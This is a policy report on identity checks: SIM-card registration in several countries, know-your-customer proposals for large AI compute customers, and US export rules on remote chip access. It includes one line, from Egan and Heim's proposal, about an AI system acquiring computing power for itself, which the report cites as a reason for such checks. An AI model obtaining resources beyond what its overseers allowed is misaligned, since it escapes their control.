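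South Africa's mobile operators have proposed tighter rules. *Telecoms industry to tighten SIM card verification* (Malinga, 2026) reports that their association announced in June 2026 that it had completed a framework agreement with the government. The agreement provides for stronger identity verification, closer monitoring of compliance, more oversight of distributors and more cooperation with the police. The measures bind everyone who distributes, sells or activates SIMs for a participating operator. They are meant as a stopgap while the government considers amending the registration law, and are separate from the communications regulator's draft rules on biometrics.

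Malinga describes how criminals got round the old system with fake documents, stolen identities, corrupt retailers and bulk registrations, so investigators who traced a number often found a false or incomplete name. The industry commentator Adrian Schofield adds that court-ordered interception is pointless if the police cannot trace communications back to criminals. A joint agreement also solves a commercial problem, because an operator that tightened its checks alone could lose customers to a rival with laxer ones.

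### Evidence on cases solved

The best test of attribution would be the number of cases that police solved, or solved sooner, because of a subscriber record. Such figures are hard to find, but Germany counts how often its authorities use the register. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), a challenge to German registration at the European Court of Human Rights, the applicants cited official figures showing that the number of records queried through the automated system rose from 26.62 million in 2008 to 34.83 million in 2015.

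German authorities evidently find the register worth consulting, but the number of queries does not measure how many cases it helps solve. One investigation can involve many queries, some answers will name the wrong person, and the register also covers customers with contracts, whose names operators would usually have anyway. The applicants cited the growth in queries as evidence of how serious the intrusion was.

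The court nonetheless accepted that registration "strongly simplifies and accelerates investigation", though it cited no figures on solved cases. The judges thought the attribution argument reasonable, within the latitude that states have on national security, but their finding does not measure how well registration works.

Before the Philippine SIM registration law took effect, a spokesperson for the police cybercrime unit also said that it would help officers identify offenders faster, according to Inquirer News' *PNP* (2022). The unit had complained that warrants for user data took time and that courts sometimes refused them. Some of the expected gain may therefore have come from easier access to data rather than from operators holding verified names. Of the 4,254 SIM-related offences that the unit recorded in the first nine months of 2022, 4,193 were online scams involving electronic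 wallets. Payment records might also lead to a suspect in such cases, so a fair test would have to separate the SIM register's contribution from theirs.

### Does each tightening admit failure?

Critics can point to a pattern in which governments promise that registration will defeat anonymous crime, criminals find a way around it, and governments then demand more proof from everyone. If recording names had worked, Pakistan would not have needed fingerprints and Indonesia would not have needed face scans. Each round costs more and collects more sensitive data, and nobody can be sure it will be the last. Some governments have abandoned a register rather than repair it, as Mexico did with its first.

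Defenders argue that flawed checks do not discredit the aim of registration. Germany's government told the court in *Breyer* that a 2016 amendment had further restricted ways of evading the law, and the court held that possible evasion did not undermine the law's overall usefulness. Joelsson, the Swedish fraud officer, conceded that professional criminals would still find ways around registration but expected it to make their work harder. On this view, the law will never stop evasion entirely, but it succeeds if it makes evasion slower, more expensive and more likely to leave a witness.

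The argument for stricter checks is a good one where a new check closes a known gap. For example, a face scan makes a stolen identity number less useful. But supporters can also use the argument to excuse any disappointing result, by saying that the scheme needed stricter checks. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance what should change, such as the share of traced numbers that lead police to the actual user, or the black-market price of a registered SIM. Researchers at Cambridge already track prices for phone-verified fake accounts, which are relevant to the price of registered SIMs.

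Indonesia could test whether checked registration helps police identify offenders. It now has tens of millions of lines registered with a face check, alongside some 255 million older ones. Police could record how often each kind appears in fraud cases and how often the registered name belongs to the offender. The comparison would be imperfect, because new customers may differ from old ones and some retailers have already tried to bypass the face check, but it would provide better evidence about attribution than another count of offences.

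## The case for identifying large compute customers, and the rules adopted

Indonesia has almost 300 million phone lines to register. Advocates of compute customer identification want to check far fewer customers, because very few organisations can pay for the computing power that the most capable AI models need. Egan and Heim (2023) set out a detailed proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They want the US government to require providers to run know-your-customer checks on anyone who rents enough compute to train a frontier model, which they define as a highly capable model that could have dangerous capabilities.

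### Why check at the provider

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). American cloud providers also did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips.

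Egan and Heim oppose closing this gap with a blanket ban. They argue that a ban would take business from American cloud companies and push China to develop its own chips or rent elsewhere. They would rather let most rentals continue and watch who is renting, because a rental is easier to control than a sale. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, but a seller can't take back a chip that has left the country, and the buyer can combine it with others.

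Their other reasons apply to American customers as much as to Chinese ones. More training compute usually produces a more capable model, so a list of the largest renters would roughly match the companies at the frontier. Officials could talk to those companies early about risks and check whether they were keeping their voluntary safety commitments. If a later law required developers to meet safety standards, providers could withhold chips from those that didn't comply. Egan and Heim add in a footnote that checking that a real legal entity is behind each account could stop an AI system from acquiring computing power for itself.

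Police can't tell from a SIM register which subscribers to worry about, but an order for thousands of connected AI chips is unusual enough to justify a few questions. The order still shows little about the customer's intentions.

A threshold at the frontier also misses dangerous work that needs less compute. Egan and Heim accept this and would leave smaller models to other safeguards, although some had already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks. A bigger gap is that some leading developers own their data centers and don't need to rent compute. The proposal could be extended to chips that a company uses in-house, but Egan and Heim think the president would probably have to grant new authority for that.

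### How the scheme would work

The government would first set a threshold, measured in total operations. A provider can calculate a customer's total from billing records by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they were in use. For example, a thousand chips, each performing 1,000 trillion operations per second, can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 30 days. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the most capable models of 2023. They cited an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million.

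Egan and Heim also want the threshold to change over time. When they wrote, training requirements were doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, a leading model would need between 8 and 64 times as much compute after three years, and a fixed threshold would cover many companies whose models were no longer among the most advanced. But developers learn to get the same performance from less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Egan and Heim leave government and industry to weigh these trends in regular reviews.

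Whoever conducts those reviews would have to decide what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to keep track of the leading developers has to rise as their training runs get larger, while one meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and the number of customers to check will grow.

Above the threshold, the provider would identify the company, its directors and its board members, and ask for proof of incorporation. For key staff and every beneficial owner it would record a full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. It would check these details against official registries, ask what the compute was for, and keep a record of everyone it supplied or turned away. It would also watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training from a customer who had said they would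 only run a finished model.

Providers would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim suggest several possible signs:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names organisations that American exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a license
- funding from an unclear source
- a request for far more compute than the leading models need
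- strong links to a country of concern, judged by owners, board members, internet addresses or large flows of data

Some of these signs are broad. For example, a senior manager with a current post at a Chinese research institute would count as a link, and such posts are common in AI research. Reporting a customer is milder than refusing one, and Egan and Heim would require a license only for customers on the Entity List. Even so, a company that expects its provider to report it may rent in another country.

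The scheme would also need officials who understand the industry well enough to notice when a provider isn't complying. Egan and Heim propose a new unit in the Commerce Department, rewards for whistleblowers, and power to order a provider to cut off a customer. They cite American banking, where regulators did not enforce reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985 and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports. South Africa's experience with a barely enforced SIM law also suggests that such requirements need active enforcement.

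Such checks can be expensive in banking. U.S. financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a much lighter burden for compute, because a few large providers would be checking a small number of customers.

Finally, Egan and Heim want the United States to persuade Europe, Japan and other partners to join the scheme, and eventually to set up a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. American companies dominate cloud computing, so a purely domestic scheme would reach many foreign customers, but over time those who value privacy could move to countries with looser rules. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused to join, but Egan and Heim would try diplomacy first.

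### Why a threshold spares ordinary users

Egan and Heim expect demand for AI compute to be bimodal, with most customers using very little, a few using an enormous amount, and hardly any in between. A university group renting a few dozen chips won't accidentally cross a threshold set at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4.

Customers above the threshold also rarely buy on demand. They need thousands of chips connected at high speed, and because these are scarce, they have to book in advance and negotiate with a sales team. The provider may already be checking whether they can pay. An identity check would add some paperwork to a deal that already takes time and involves tens of millions of dollars. Having to produce documents is a much larger burden, relative to the purchase, for someone buying a SIM card for a few dollars.

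Some customers will buy more compute gradually, so the provider would set alerts at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut off access. The threshold could also apply to a few developers whose models are smaller than it is meant to cover, because development can use two to four times as much compute in total as the final training run.

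Providers could do all this without looking at a customer's code or data, but they also can't easily confirm what the customer is doing. Some sell "confidential computing", designed to make it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. Training a model and running one can both use large amounts of compute, although how the chips are networked gives some indication of which is happening.

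A developer could also try to stay below the threshold by dividing its work. When American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, customers split theirs across days or accounts. Congress made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. A single compute provider can look for accounts that belong together, but spotting a customer who uses several providers requires them to compare records, which might break competition law. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Structuring is less convenient for an AI developer than for a bank customer, because training works best on one large cluster.

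The argument that ordinary users have little to fear is convincing as long as the threshold stays near the frontier. But officials can lower the threshold, and Egan and Heim themselves give a reason they might.

### The 2024 proposal: all foreign customers

In 2021 President Trump had already ordered the Commerce Department to make infrastructure providers identify their customers, as a measure against cyberattacks. Egan and Heim saw a chance to combine this broader measure with the identification of large compute customers, with a light check on everyone and a thorough one on customers near the AI frontier. The rule that the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed in January 2024 added AI to the cybersecurity measure and would have required small foreign customers to identify themselves too.

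The proposal covered infrastructure as a service of any size, including free trials, so it would have applied to a student in Germany trying out one small American server.

A provider first had to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, a category that included citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone in the United States. If they all were, the provider had nothing more to do. A beneficial owner was an individual who had substantial control of the customer or owned at least 25% of it. A foreign owner therefore could not have avoided the checks by registering a company in Delaware.

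For foreign customers, the provider had to obtain a name, address, email address, phone number and the places where they would use the service, as well as the payment and login records that civil-liberties groups objected to. Corporate customers also had to name their beneficial owners. The provider could verify identities with documents, by other means, or both, but it needed a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It also needed a written policy on when to refuse, restrict or close the accounts of customers it couldn't identify.

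Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to run the same kind of program. Their American supplier would have had to certify each reseller's program to the department every year, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem.

The proposal also required providers to report when foreign customers trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. It defined such uses broadly, including discovering software vulnerabilities, selecting targets and producing disinformation. It didn't specify how large a model had to be, because the department planned to publish the technical conditions separately. Providers also had to describe the tools they used to detect such training. A provider with a program against abuse could qualify for an exemption, but would still have to report AI training.

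The Department of Commerce proposal has not become law. In a copy from March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed and not enacted. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it, President Biden's order on AI, in January 2025. The rule that took effect in November 2026 amends other parts of the federal regulations and does not revive the proposal.

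### The 2026 rule: the owners of large customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the agency collects comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, following an executive order that changed the government's terminology.

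The rule reverses much of the 2009 position on cloud computing. It brings controls on remote access closer to the existing controls on shipping chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

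It works through the chips themselves. Under a new section of the export regulations, 15 CFR 744.24, a company needs a license to export an advanced AI chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country if the company knows that three things are true:

1. The chip will go into a data center that supplies computing power to others.
2. That data center will supply more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to a restricted customer.
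3. The customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China and Hong Kong.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide each application case by case, as it does for some direct sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licenses to sell certain chips to China and Macau. Within a year, BIS relaxed its policy on some sales and tightened its control of rentals.

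Companies mainly have to investigate who owns their customers. Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company can't protect itself by deliberately not asking. An exporter therefore has to ask the data center who its large customers are, and the data center has to find out who owns them. If a company registered in Singapore rents the chips, the data center still has to check who owns it, because the company's ultimate parent may be in Beijing.

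This duty continues after the sale. If a data center buys chips to serve European customers and later starts serving a large Chinese customer, whoever makes that change, including the data center's owner or operator, would need a license, even if they had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the control still applies when a manufacturer builds the American chip into a foreign-made product. Other export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content.

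The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A provider can't stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between two such sites. Sites without these links appear to have separate limits, which helps customers with many small jobs more than those that need a large cluster. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the compute that serves customers from the listed countries, and to comment on how BIS adds up capacity.

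BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show people, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption lets Chinese companies keep renting chips for a large and mostly harmless business. It also makes enforcement harder, because a provider that relies on the exemption has to know what the customer is doing as well as who owns it. A cluster that runs a recommender system one week could train a language model the next, and providers have trouble verifying what customers say about their work.

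Data centers that were already supplying large amounts of compute to restricted customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

The rule is more forceful abroad than the one Egan and Heim had in mind. It requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion. At the same time, it formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that was never enforced.

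### The threshold as a number of chips

A threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is easier to picture as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Nvidia's specification for the fastest version gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but this assumes a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data. The export rules count performance without the shortcut, which is half as high, or about 989.5 trillion. The calculation is then:

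- TPP of one H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- Chips needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A customer can therefore rent about 750 H100s before the rule applies. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, that many would cost around $13 million a year, so few individuals or small firms will come near the limit. With chips twice as fast, about 380 would reach it.

This threshold, set in TPP, measures how much computing a customer can do at any moment, while Egan and Heim's measures the total over a project. Comparing the two requires assuming a length of time. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, or about 2.4 × 10^25 in a year at full speed. Chips in a real training run might achieve 40% of that, or roughly 10^25. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a customer at the limit would need around two years to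 repeat it.

The American rule thus applies to much smaller customers than Egan and Heim wanted to check, if those customers have owners in the listed countries. The measure suits an export control that covers running AI models as well as training them. A company that runs a finished model for military planners may never do a large training run, but it still needs many chips at once. Egan and Heim's proposal did not cover running models.

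### Who each design would cover

The 2024 proposal would have required providers to identify their foreign customers. The 2026 rule requires companies to find out who owns a large customer. Egan and Heim would require both, for American and foreign customers alike, but only near the frontier. Four hypothetical customers show how much these differences matter in practice.

| Customer | Egan and Heim | 2024 proposal | 2026 rule |
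|---|---|---|---|
| A student in Germany with one small server from an American provider | No check | Identity check | No license needed |
| An American-owned company in Texas renting 20,000 H100s to train a frontier model | Full check | Provider confirms US status only | No license needed |
| A Singapore company with a parent in Beijing, renting 20,000 H100s from a Japanese provider in Japan | Full check only if Japan adopts the scheme | Identity check only if the provider resells an American service | License needed for the chips |
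| A Beijing company renting 20,000 H100s in Virginia from an American provider | Full check and probably a report | Identity check and possibly a report on AI training | Apparently no license needed |

The example of the student shows why the 2024 proposal drew so many privacy objections. The example of the Texas company shows that the 2026 rule does little to address the safety of frontier models, since American developers can rent as much computing power as they like without a check. The rule addresses only one of Egan and Heim's reasons for identifying customers, which was to keep computing power from foreign adversaries. On that point it goes further than they proposed, because it covers every large customer headquartered in the listed countries, whereas they would have required licenses only for customers on the Entity List.

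The Virginia case is less certain. The rule applies when someone exports a chip or moves it within a foreign country, and neither happens to a chip that stays in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the restrictions as applying to exports to "overseas data centers", and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as applying to sales to third-party data centers abroad. A Chinese company may therefore still be able to rent chips in the United States that it can't rent in Japan without a license.

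Congress had not closed this gap by late June 2026, when Moolenaar and Congressman Josh Gottheimer introduced the Cloud Security Act, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill is aimed at foreign adversaries who rent computing power from US-based providers. Gottheimer said adversaries can't be allowed to get round export controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". But the bill would only allow, not require, providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. That would give legal cover to a provider that already had suspicions, but one that had never asked who owned its customer might have nothing to report.

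## Whether SIM registration has reduced crime

After more than twenty years of SIM registration, nobody seems to have properly measured its effect on crime. Comparing the number of offences before and after a mandate, or counting how often criminals use anonymous phones, doesn't show how much crime there would have been without the law.

### The claim that there is no evidence

The claim that critics repeat most often comes from GSMA, the mobile operators' association. *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (GSMA, 2013) said there was no empirical evidence that mandates reduce crime, or that countries without one run a greater risk of crime or terrorism. In 2016 GSMA wrote that no evidence showed that registration "directly leads to a reduction in crime", and its current policy handbook uses the same words. The added word "directly" leaves room for slower effects, such as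 police catching more offenders because they can look up a name.

GSMA cited two works for its 2013 claim. The 2006 survey for Canada's privacy commissioner compared countries' rules, and Jentzsch's *Implications of Mandatory Registration of Mobile Phone Users in Africa* estimated how registration affected the growth of phone use. Neither set out to measure crime, so GSMA was reporting a gap in the research.

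Writers on the subject often treat a gap in the evidence as a finding that registration has no effect. GSMA discussed "the absence of a link" between registration and crime reduction, as if someone had looked for the link and failed to find it. Statewatch, a civil-liberties group, wrote that the existing evidence is clear and that registration "has no direct effect", relying partly on GSMA's account of Mexico. ENACT (2020), a research project on organised crime in Africa, was more careful, writing that there was no empirical evidence that registration reduces crime or helps law enforcement and counterterrorism.

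A SIM-registration law could easily reduce crime without a detectable change in national crime figures. Suppose a country records 10,000 extortions a year, and the total normally rises or falls by 15%. A mandate that prevented 5% of them would prevent 500 extortions, but that drop would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in the annual count.

The lack of published figures showing a large fall in crime after SIM registration is evidence against a large effect. Most governments require registration, many of those have faced lawsuits or protests over it, and they hold the police records. If registration had halved kidnapping somewhere, the government there would probably have published the figures. The lack of such figures is much weaker evidence against a small effect, and very weak evidence against a benefit to investigations, because police forces rarely publish how they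 identified a suspect.

### What governments found when they asked

The European Commission's 2012 inquiry came closest to a systematic review. According to GSMA, the home affairs commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, concluded from member states' replies that there was no evidence "of any need for a common EU approach in this area".

The Commission's conclusion is narrower than critics sometimes suggest, because a national register might help the German police without giving Ireland a reason to build one. But Malmström referred to benefits for criminal investigation, which is where supporters expect registration to help most. Several member states already had mandates and could have submitted figures on solved cases, but whatever they submitted did not persuade the Commission.

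Britain considered a mandate after the London bombings of July 2005. An expert group of police representatives, security and intelligence agencies and communications companies examined the idea and wrote a confidential report. A minister, Lord West, later told Parliament that the group had expected no "significant new benefits to the investigatory process". The group also thought that compulsion would weaken operators' existing voluntary registration schemes. This is plausible because people who register by choice have little reason to lie, and a mandate would mix their details with false ones.

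Britain's conclusion deserves some weight because police and intelligence agencies had the most to gain from a register. But it was a prediction, made in a country with many other ways to trace a suspect, and outsiders can't check the reasoning behind it. Britain's police inspectorate has since suggested that the Home Office review the question.

The Czech Republic, Romania and New Zealand had also considered and rejected a mandate by 2013. They did not publish detailed assessments, but GSMA says that, according to reports, a key reason was the lack of evidence that a mandate would significantly help criminal investigations. Their refusals suggest that supporters had not proved their case. Like Canada's and Ireland's refusals, they provide no evidence of how a mandate performs once adopted.

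### How often criminals use anonymous phones

Supporters often rely on a different kind of figure, the share of crimes in which the offender used an anonymous phone. The Swiss politician Doris Leuthard told parliament in 2003 that prepaid phones featured in 60–70% of interception operations and in 90–100% of organised crime cases. A bill in Gaceta del Congreso (2025), the official journal of Colombia's congress, cites police data showing that between 2020 and 2023, about 42% of reported extortion cases and 60% of kidnappings for ransom involved lines that were anonymous or wrongly registered.

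Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common prepaid phones are overall. In Mexico, for example, 83% of mobile lines were prepaid in 2021. If four in five extortion calls there came from prepaid lines, that would not show that extortionists prefer them, because a line chosen at random would be prepaid about as often.

The Colombian figure is more useful as an upper limit. If it is accurate, a perfect register could have removed the anonymous line from at most 42% of extortion cases, and it would have prevented all of those only if every offender had given up. If half had borrowed a registered phone instead, extortion would have fallen by 21%. The figure also combines anonymous lines with wrongly registered ones. A law that only required shops to write down a name would turn some anonymous lines into wrongly registered ones without helping the police.

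### The missing study

A limited search in late 2026, which did not cover the main journal databases, found no study that isolates the effect of SIM registration on crime. One may exist in a specialist journal or in a language the search missed. The studies it found measure other things, though some show how a researcher could isolate this effect.

Jentzsch's is the nearest in method. She followed 32 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 2000 to 2010 and used a fixed-effects model, which compares each country with itself over time. Applied to crime, a simple version of the model would be:

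crime in country *c* in year *t* = *a*(*c*) + *b*(*t*) + *β* × mandate(*c*, *t*) + error

Here *a*(*c*) captures lasting differences between countries, such as the strength of their courts, and *b*(*t*) captures changes that affect all of them in the same year, such as a recession. The mandate term is 1 if the country requires registration that year and 0 if it does not. The number of interest is *β*, the average change in crime associated with a mandate after accounting for the other two terms.

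Jentzsch found that mandatory registration slowed the growth of mobile phone use. Most of the mandates in her sample dated from 2006 or later, so she could observe at most a few years of each. If registration leaves fewer phones in use, phone fraud may fall simply because criminals have fewer people to call, even if the register deters none of them. A study of registration's effect on crime would therefore have to count offences per active line as well as per person.

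A more serious weakness of the model is that governments tend to adopt registration after a bombing or a wave of kidnappings, when crime is unusually high. Crime often falls after a peak anyway, and that fall would appear in the model as an effect of the mandate. A mandate adopted during a long rise in crime could instead appear to have increased it. Countries also define and record extortion differently, and may change their methods in the same year they adopt a mandate. A researcher would need several years of data from before each mandate to check that crime had been following the same trend in adopting countries as in the others.

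China would be a good place to study whether SIM registration reduces crime, since it has strict rules, a known deadline and plentiful data. In 2016 its industry ministry ordered operators to apply real-name registration to all users by 30 June 2017 and allowed them to cut off anyone who refused. According to China Daily (2016), the state news agency Xinhua expected this to reduce telecom fraud but not fully contain it. Fraudsters could still call from phones registered abroad, or use fake base stations, which send calls and messages to nearby phones without going through the real network.

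The Chinese studies found for this report do not test the prediction. In *Does Real-name Registration System Improve the Performance of Basic Telecom Operators?*, Yang, Liu and Li (2018), one of whom worked for China Telecom, examined how registration affected phone companies' performance. *Deterrent Impact of Penal Policies on Telecom-Fraud in China* (2026) uses 108,478 fraud cases to examine how legally prescribed aggravating factors affect later fraud. A dataset of that size, if it included dates and places, could in principle show whether fraud fell faster after June 2017 in provinces where more people had been using unregistered SIMs.

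Research in Africa has recorded people's opinions about safety but has hardly measured safety itself. *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023), an interview study in Kenya and Tanzania, found overwhelming support for registration among participants, who felt that it improved their security. One explained that if a fraudster takes over your number, you can find out the thief's name. Some participants doubted that registration was enough without biometrics or stricter control of sales agents. The overall support is a good reason to take registration seriously as a policy people may want, but it doesn't show that registration has made them safer.

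PRNigeria's *Rising Insecurity Raises Questions Over Effectiveness of Nigeria’s NIN-SIM Policy* points to more than 4,700 kidnapping victims in 2024 and 2025, despite Nigeria's policy of linking SIMs to national identity numbers. That total can't show how many people kidnappers would have taken without the policy. The article also found little sign that the authorities were systematically tracking ransom calls, which is more revealing because a register can't help solve kidnappings if nobody uses it to look up the kidnappers' numbers.

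Police in the Philippines credited SIM registration with a large fall in cybercrime. Within months, the Computer Professionals' Union, a group of IT workers, criticised the government because cybercrime had increased despite the law, according to *Loopholes in SIM registration law lead to rise in cybercrimes* (2024). Each side could choose a period that supported its claim, and neither had a comparison group.

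### Mexico's first register

Critics cite Mexico most often because it adopted a register, assessed it and abolished it. The country is now on its third attempt at a register.

Mexico's first register was the National Registry of Mobile Phone Users, known as Renaut. The government published the decree on 9 February 2009, and the register came into force on 10 April 2010 as a measure against extortion, threats and kidnapping, according to Portal Político. The interior ministry kept the data through the national population registry. Subscribers supplied their CURP, a personal code assigned to each resident, but the regulator's head, Mony de Swaan, was still asking the ministry to validate the codes after the register started.

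Up to 6% of some 65 million lines, or almost 4 million, were reportedly registered in false names. Very few phones are ever used for extortion, so a register that is 94% accurate can still leave criminals with far more false lines than they need.

Congress repealed the register three years after introducing it. GSMA summarises the senate's reasons. The most quoted is that extortion calls recorded each day rose by 40% between 2009 and 2010. Kidnappings rose by 8%. The senate also thought it a mistake to expect criminals to use SIMs registered in their own names or their accomplices' names. Operators had thousands of distributors who could not always check what customers told them, and customers had no incentive to correct their details when they moved. The senate also worried that the register encouraged phone theft and fraudulent registration, and that someone might misuse the data.

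The 40% rise is weak evidence that registration fails or makes crime worse, though critics usually cite it as proof.

One reason is that the register was in force for less than nine months of 2010, and not at all in 2009. Any benefit to investigations would have taken longer to appear, since police first have to trace a number, find the person and build a case.

Extortion was also already growing, and it kept growing after the register was repealed. *The Victimology of Extortions in Mexico* (Hale, 2016) cites government figures showing that reported extortion rose by 104.4% between April 2011 and January 2014, an average of about 30% a year. The period covers the last part of the register's operation, its repeal in 2012 and more than a year after that. The increase is therefore poor evidence against registration, and equally poor evidence that repealing it caused extortion to double.

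The two series also count different things. The senate's figure covers extortion calls, while Hale's covers all reported extortion, including gangs that visit shops to demand a monthly payment, which SIM registration would do little to stop. Reports are also an unreliable guide because, as Hale explains, most victims don't go to the police, either for fear of reprisals or because officers may be working with the gang. A survey of foreign chambers of commerce in Mexico avoided that problem by asking firms directly. The share of firms reporting extortion by cartels rose from 16% in 2011 to 36% in 2013, so extortion probably did increase.

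Nobody knows how much extortion there would have been in 2010 without the register. If calls would have risen by 40% anyway, the register had no effect. If they would have risen by 50%, it prevented about 7% of the calls that would otherwise have been made. If they would have risen by only 30%, it may have caused some calls.

That last possibility deserves attention because Reuters's account differs from GSMA's. In *Kidnap capital Mexico eyes biometric phone registry, sparking privacy fears*, Garrison (2021) reports that extortion calls increased by 40% after the register's data leaked onto the black market. Extortionists could use a list of names and phone numbers. But if the 40% compares 2009 with 2010, as GSMA says, it can't separate the effect of a leak from growth that was already under way.

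The senate's other reasons are more convincing than its statistics. It said the register, Renaut, was full of unchecked and outdated names, so the police could not rely on it. According to GSMA, the official assessment found that the register had failed to help prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes concerned. Supporters of checked registration can accept all of this, because Renaut was the kind of scheme they criticise. Hale adds a reason that would also apply to a better register. He says extortion thrives in Mexico because so few cases end in a successful prosecution, and an accurate name doesn't help much if the police are afraid of the person it identifies.

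### The biometric register that never started

In 2021 Mexican lawmakers tried to solve the problem of false names with biometrics. The new register nominally took effect on 17 April. In *Retos del padrón de usuarios de telefonía móvil en México*, Vargas González describes it as a national database of phone users, with their fingerprints and facial data, aimed mainly at extortion calls from prisons. He notes that there was no Mexican or international evidence that such registers reduce crime. The digital rights group R3D had urged the senate to reject the plan for the same reason, calling it essentially a new edition of the earlier register, Renaut.

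People in the debate disagreed about whether registered names would lead police to criminals. María de los Ángeles Huerta, a lawmaker from the governing party, told Reuters that criminals had used as many as 17 prepaid phones for a single kidnapping, which made them almost impossible to trace. She accepted that a criminal might ask his mother to register the line, "but at least you're going to find the criminal's mother, right?" Irene Levy, who heads the telecoms watchdog Observatel, expected criminals to pay a stranger instead. She predicted that a young person who needed the money would register the lines without knowing what they were for, and then go to jail.

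Both assumed that the offender would use someone else's name. They disagreed about how closely that person would be connected to the offender, which police could measure. Registration gives detectives a good lead if most straw registrants are the offender's relatives or friends, but if most are strangers who sold their details once, it leads detectives to a suspect who can't identify the buyer.

Mexico's Supreme Court struck down the 2021 register in 2022, before it began operating, so its effect on crime is unknown.

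### The current register

Mexico's third attempt began in early 2026 and requires people to link each mobile number to their CURP. When the Telecommunications Regulatory Commission (CRT) extended the deadlines, users had linked only 63 million lines, 40.2 million of them prepaid, according to Cuarto Poder's *Ante prórroga de líneas, alertan reciclaje de números*. The CRT set a different deadline for each final digit of the phone number, the last of which is 31 December 2026.

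Numbers ending in 0 came first, in August. El Financiero's *¿'Rebelión' en el registro de líneas móviles?* (2026) reports that users had linked 78.9% of the 12.27 million lines in that group by 19 August, and that at least 2.5 million people lost service. Analysts quoted by the newspaper called this a first sign of the policy's failure. *CRT inicia suspensión de líneas con terminación 1 por falta de registro* (López, 2026) reports that the deadline for numbers ending in 1 was 31 August, and that operators then had 72 hours to suspend unlinked lines.

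Many of the suspended lines were soon reactivated. The deadline for lines ending in 3 was 30 September. Estrada (2026) reports in *¿Tu línea termina en 3?* that users had linked 9.85 million of these lines by 4 October, including 1.2 million that operators had suspended and then reactivated. The CRT expected another 1.4 million to return within days. It planned to delete about 2.5 million more that were no longer in use, such as SIMs that came free with something else, SIMs bought by visitors and SIMs from one-off promotions.

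The CRT reported that 87.3% of lines in this group were linked, but it seems to have left disused lines out of the total. Including them would lower the share to about 72%. The CRT's figure is fairer for most purposes, since an abandoned SIM has no user to register it. But free SIMs with no names attached are useful to criminals, so deleting the disused lines may matter more for crime than the CRT's figure suggests.

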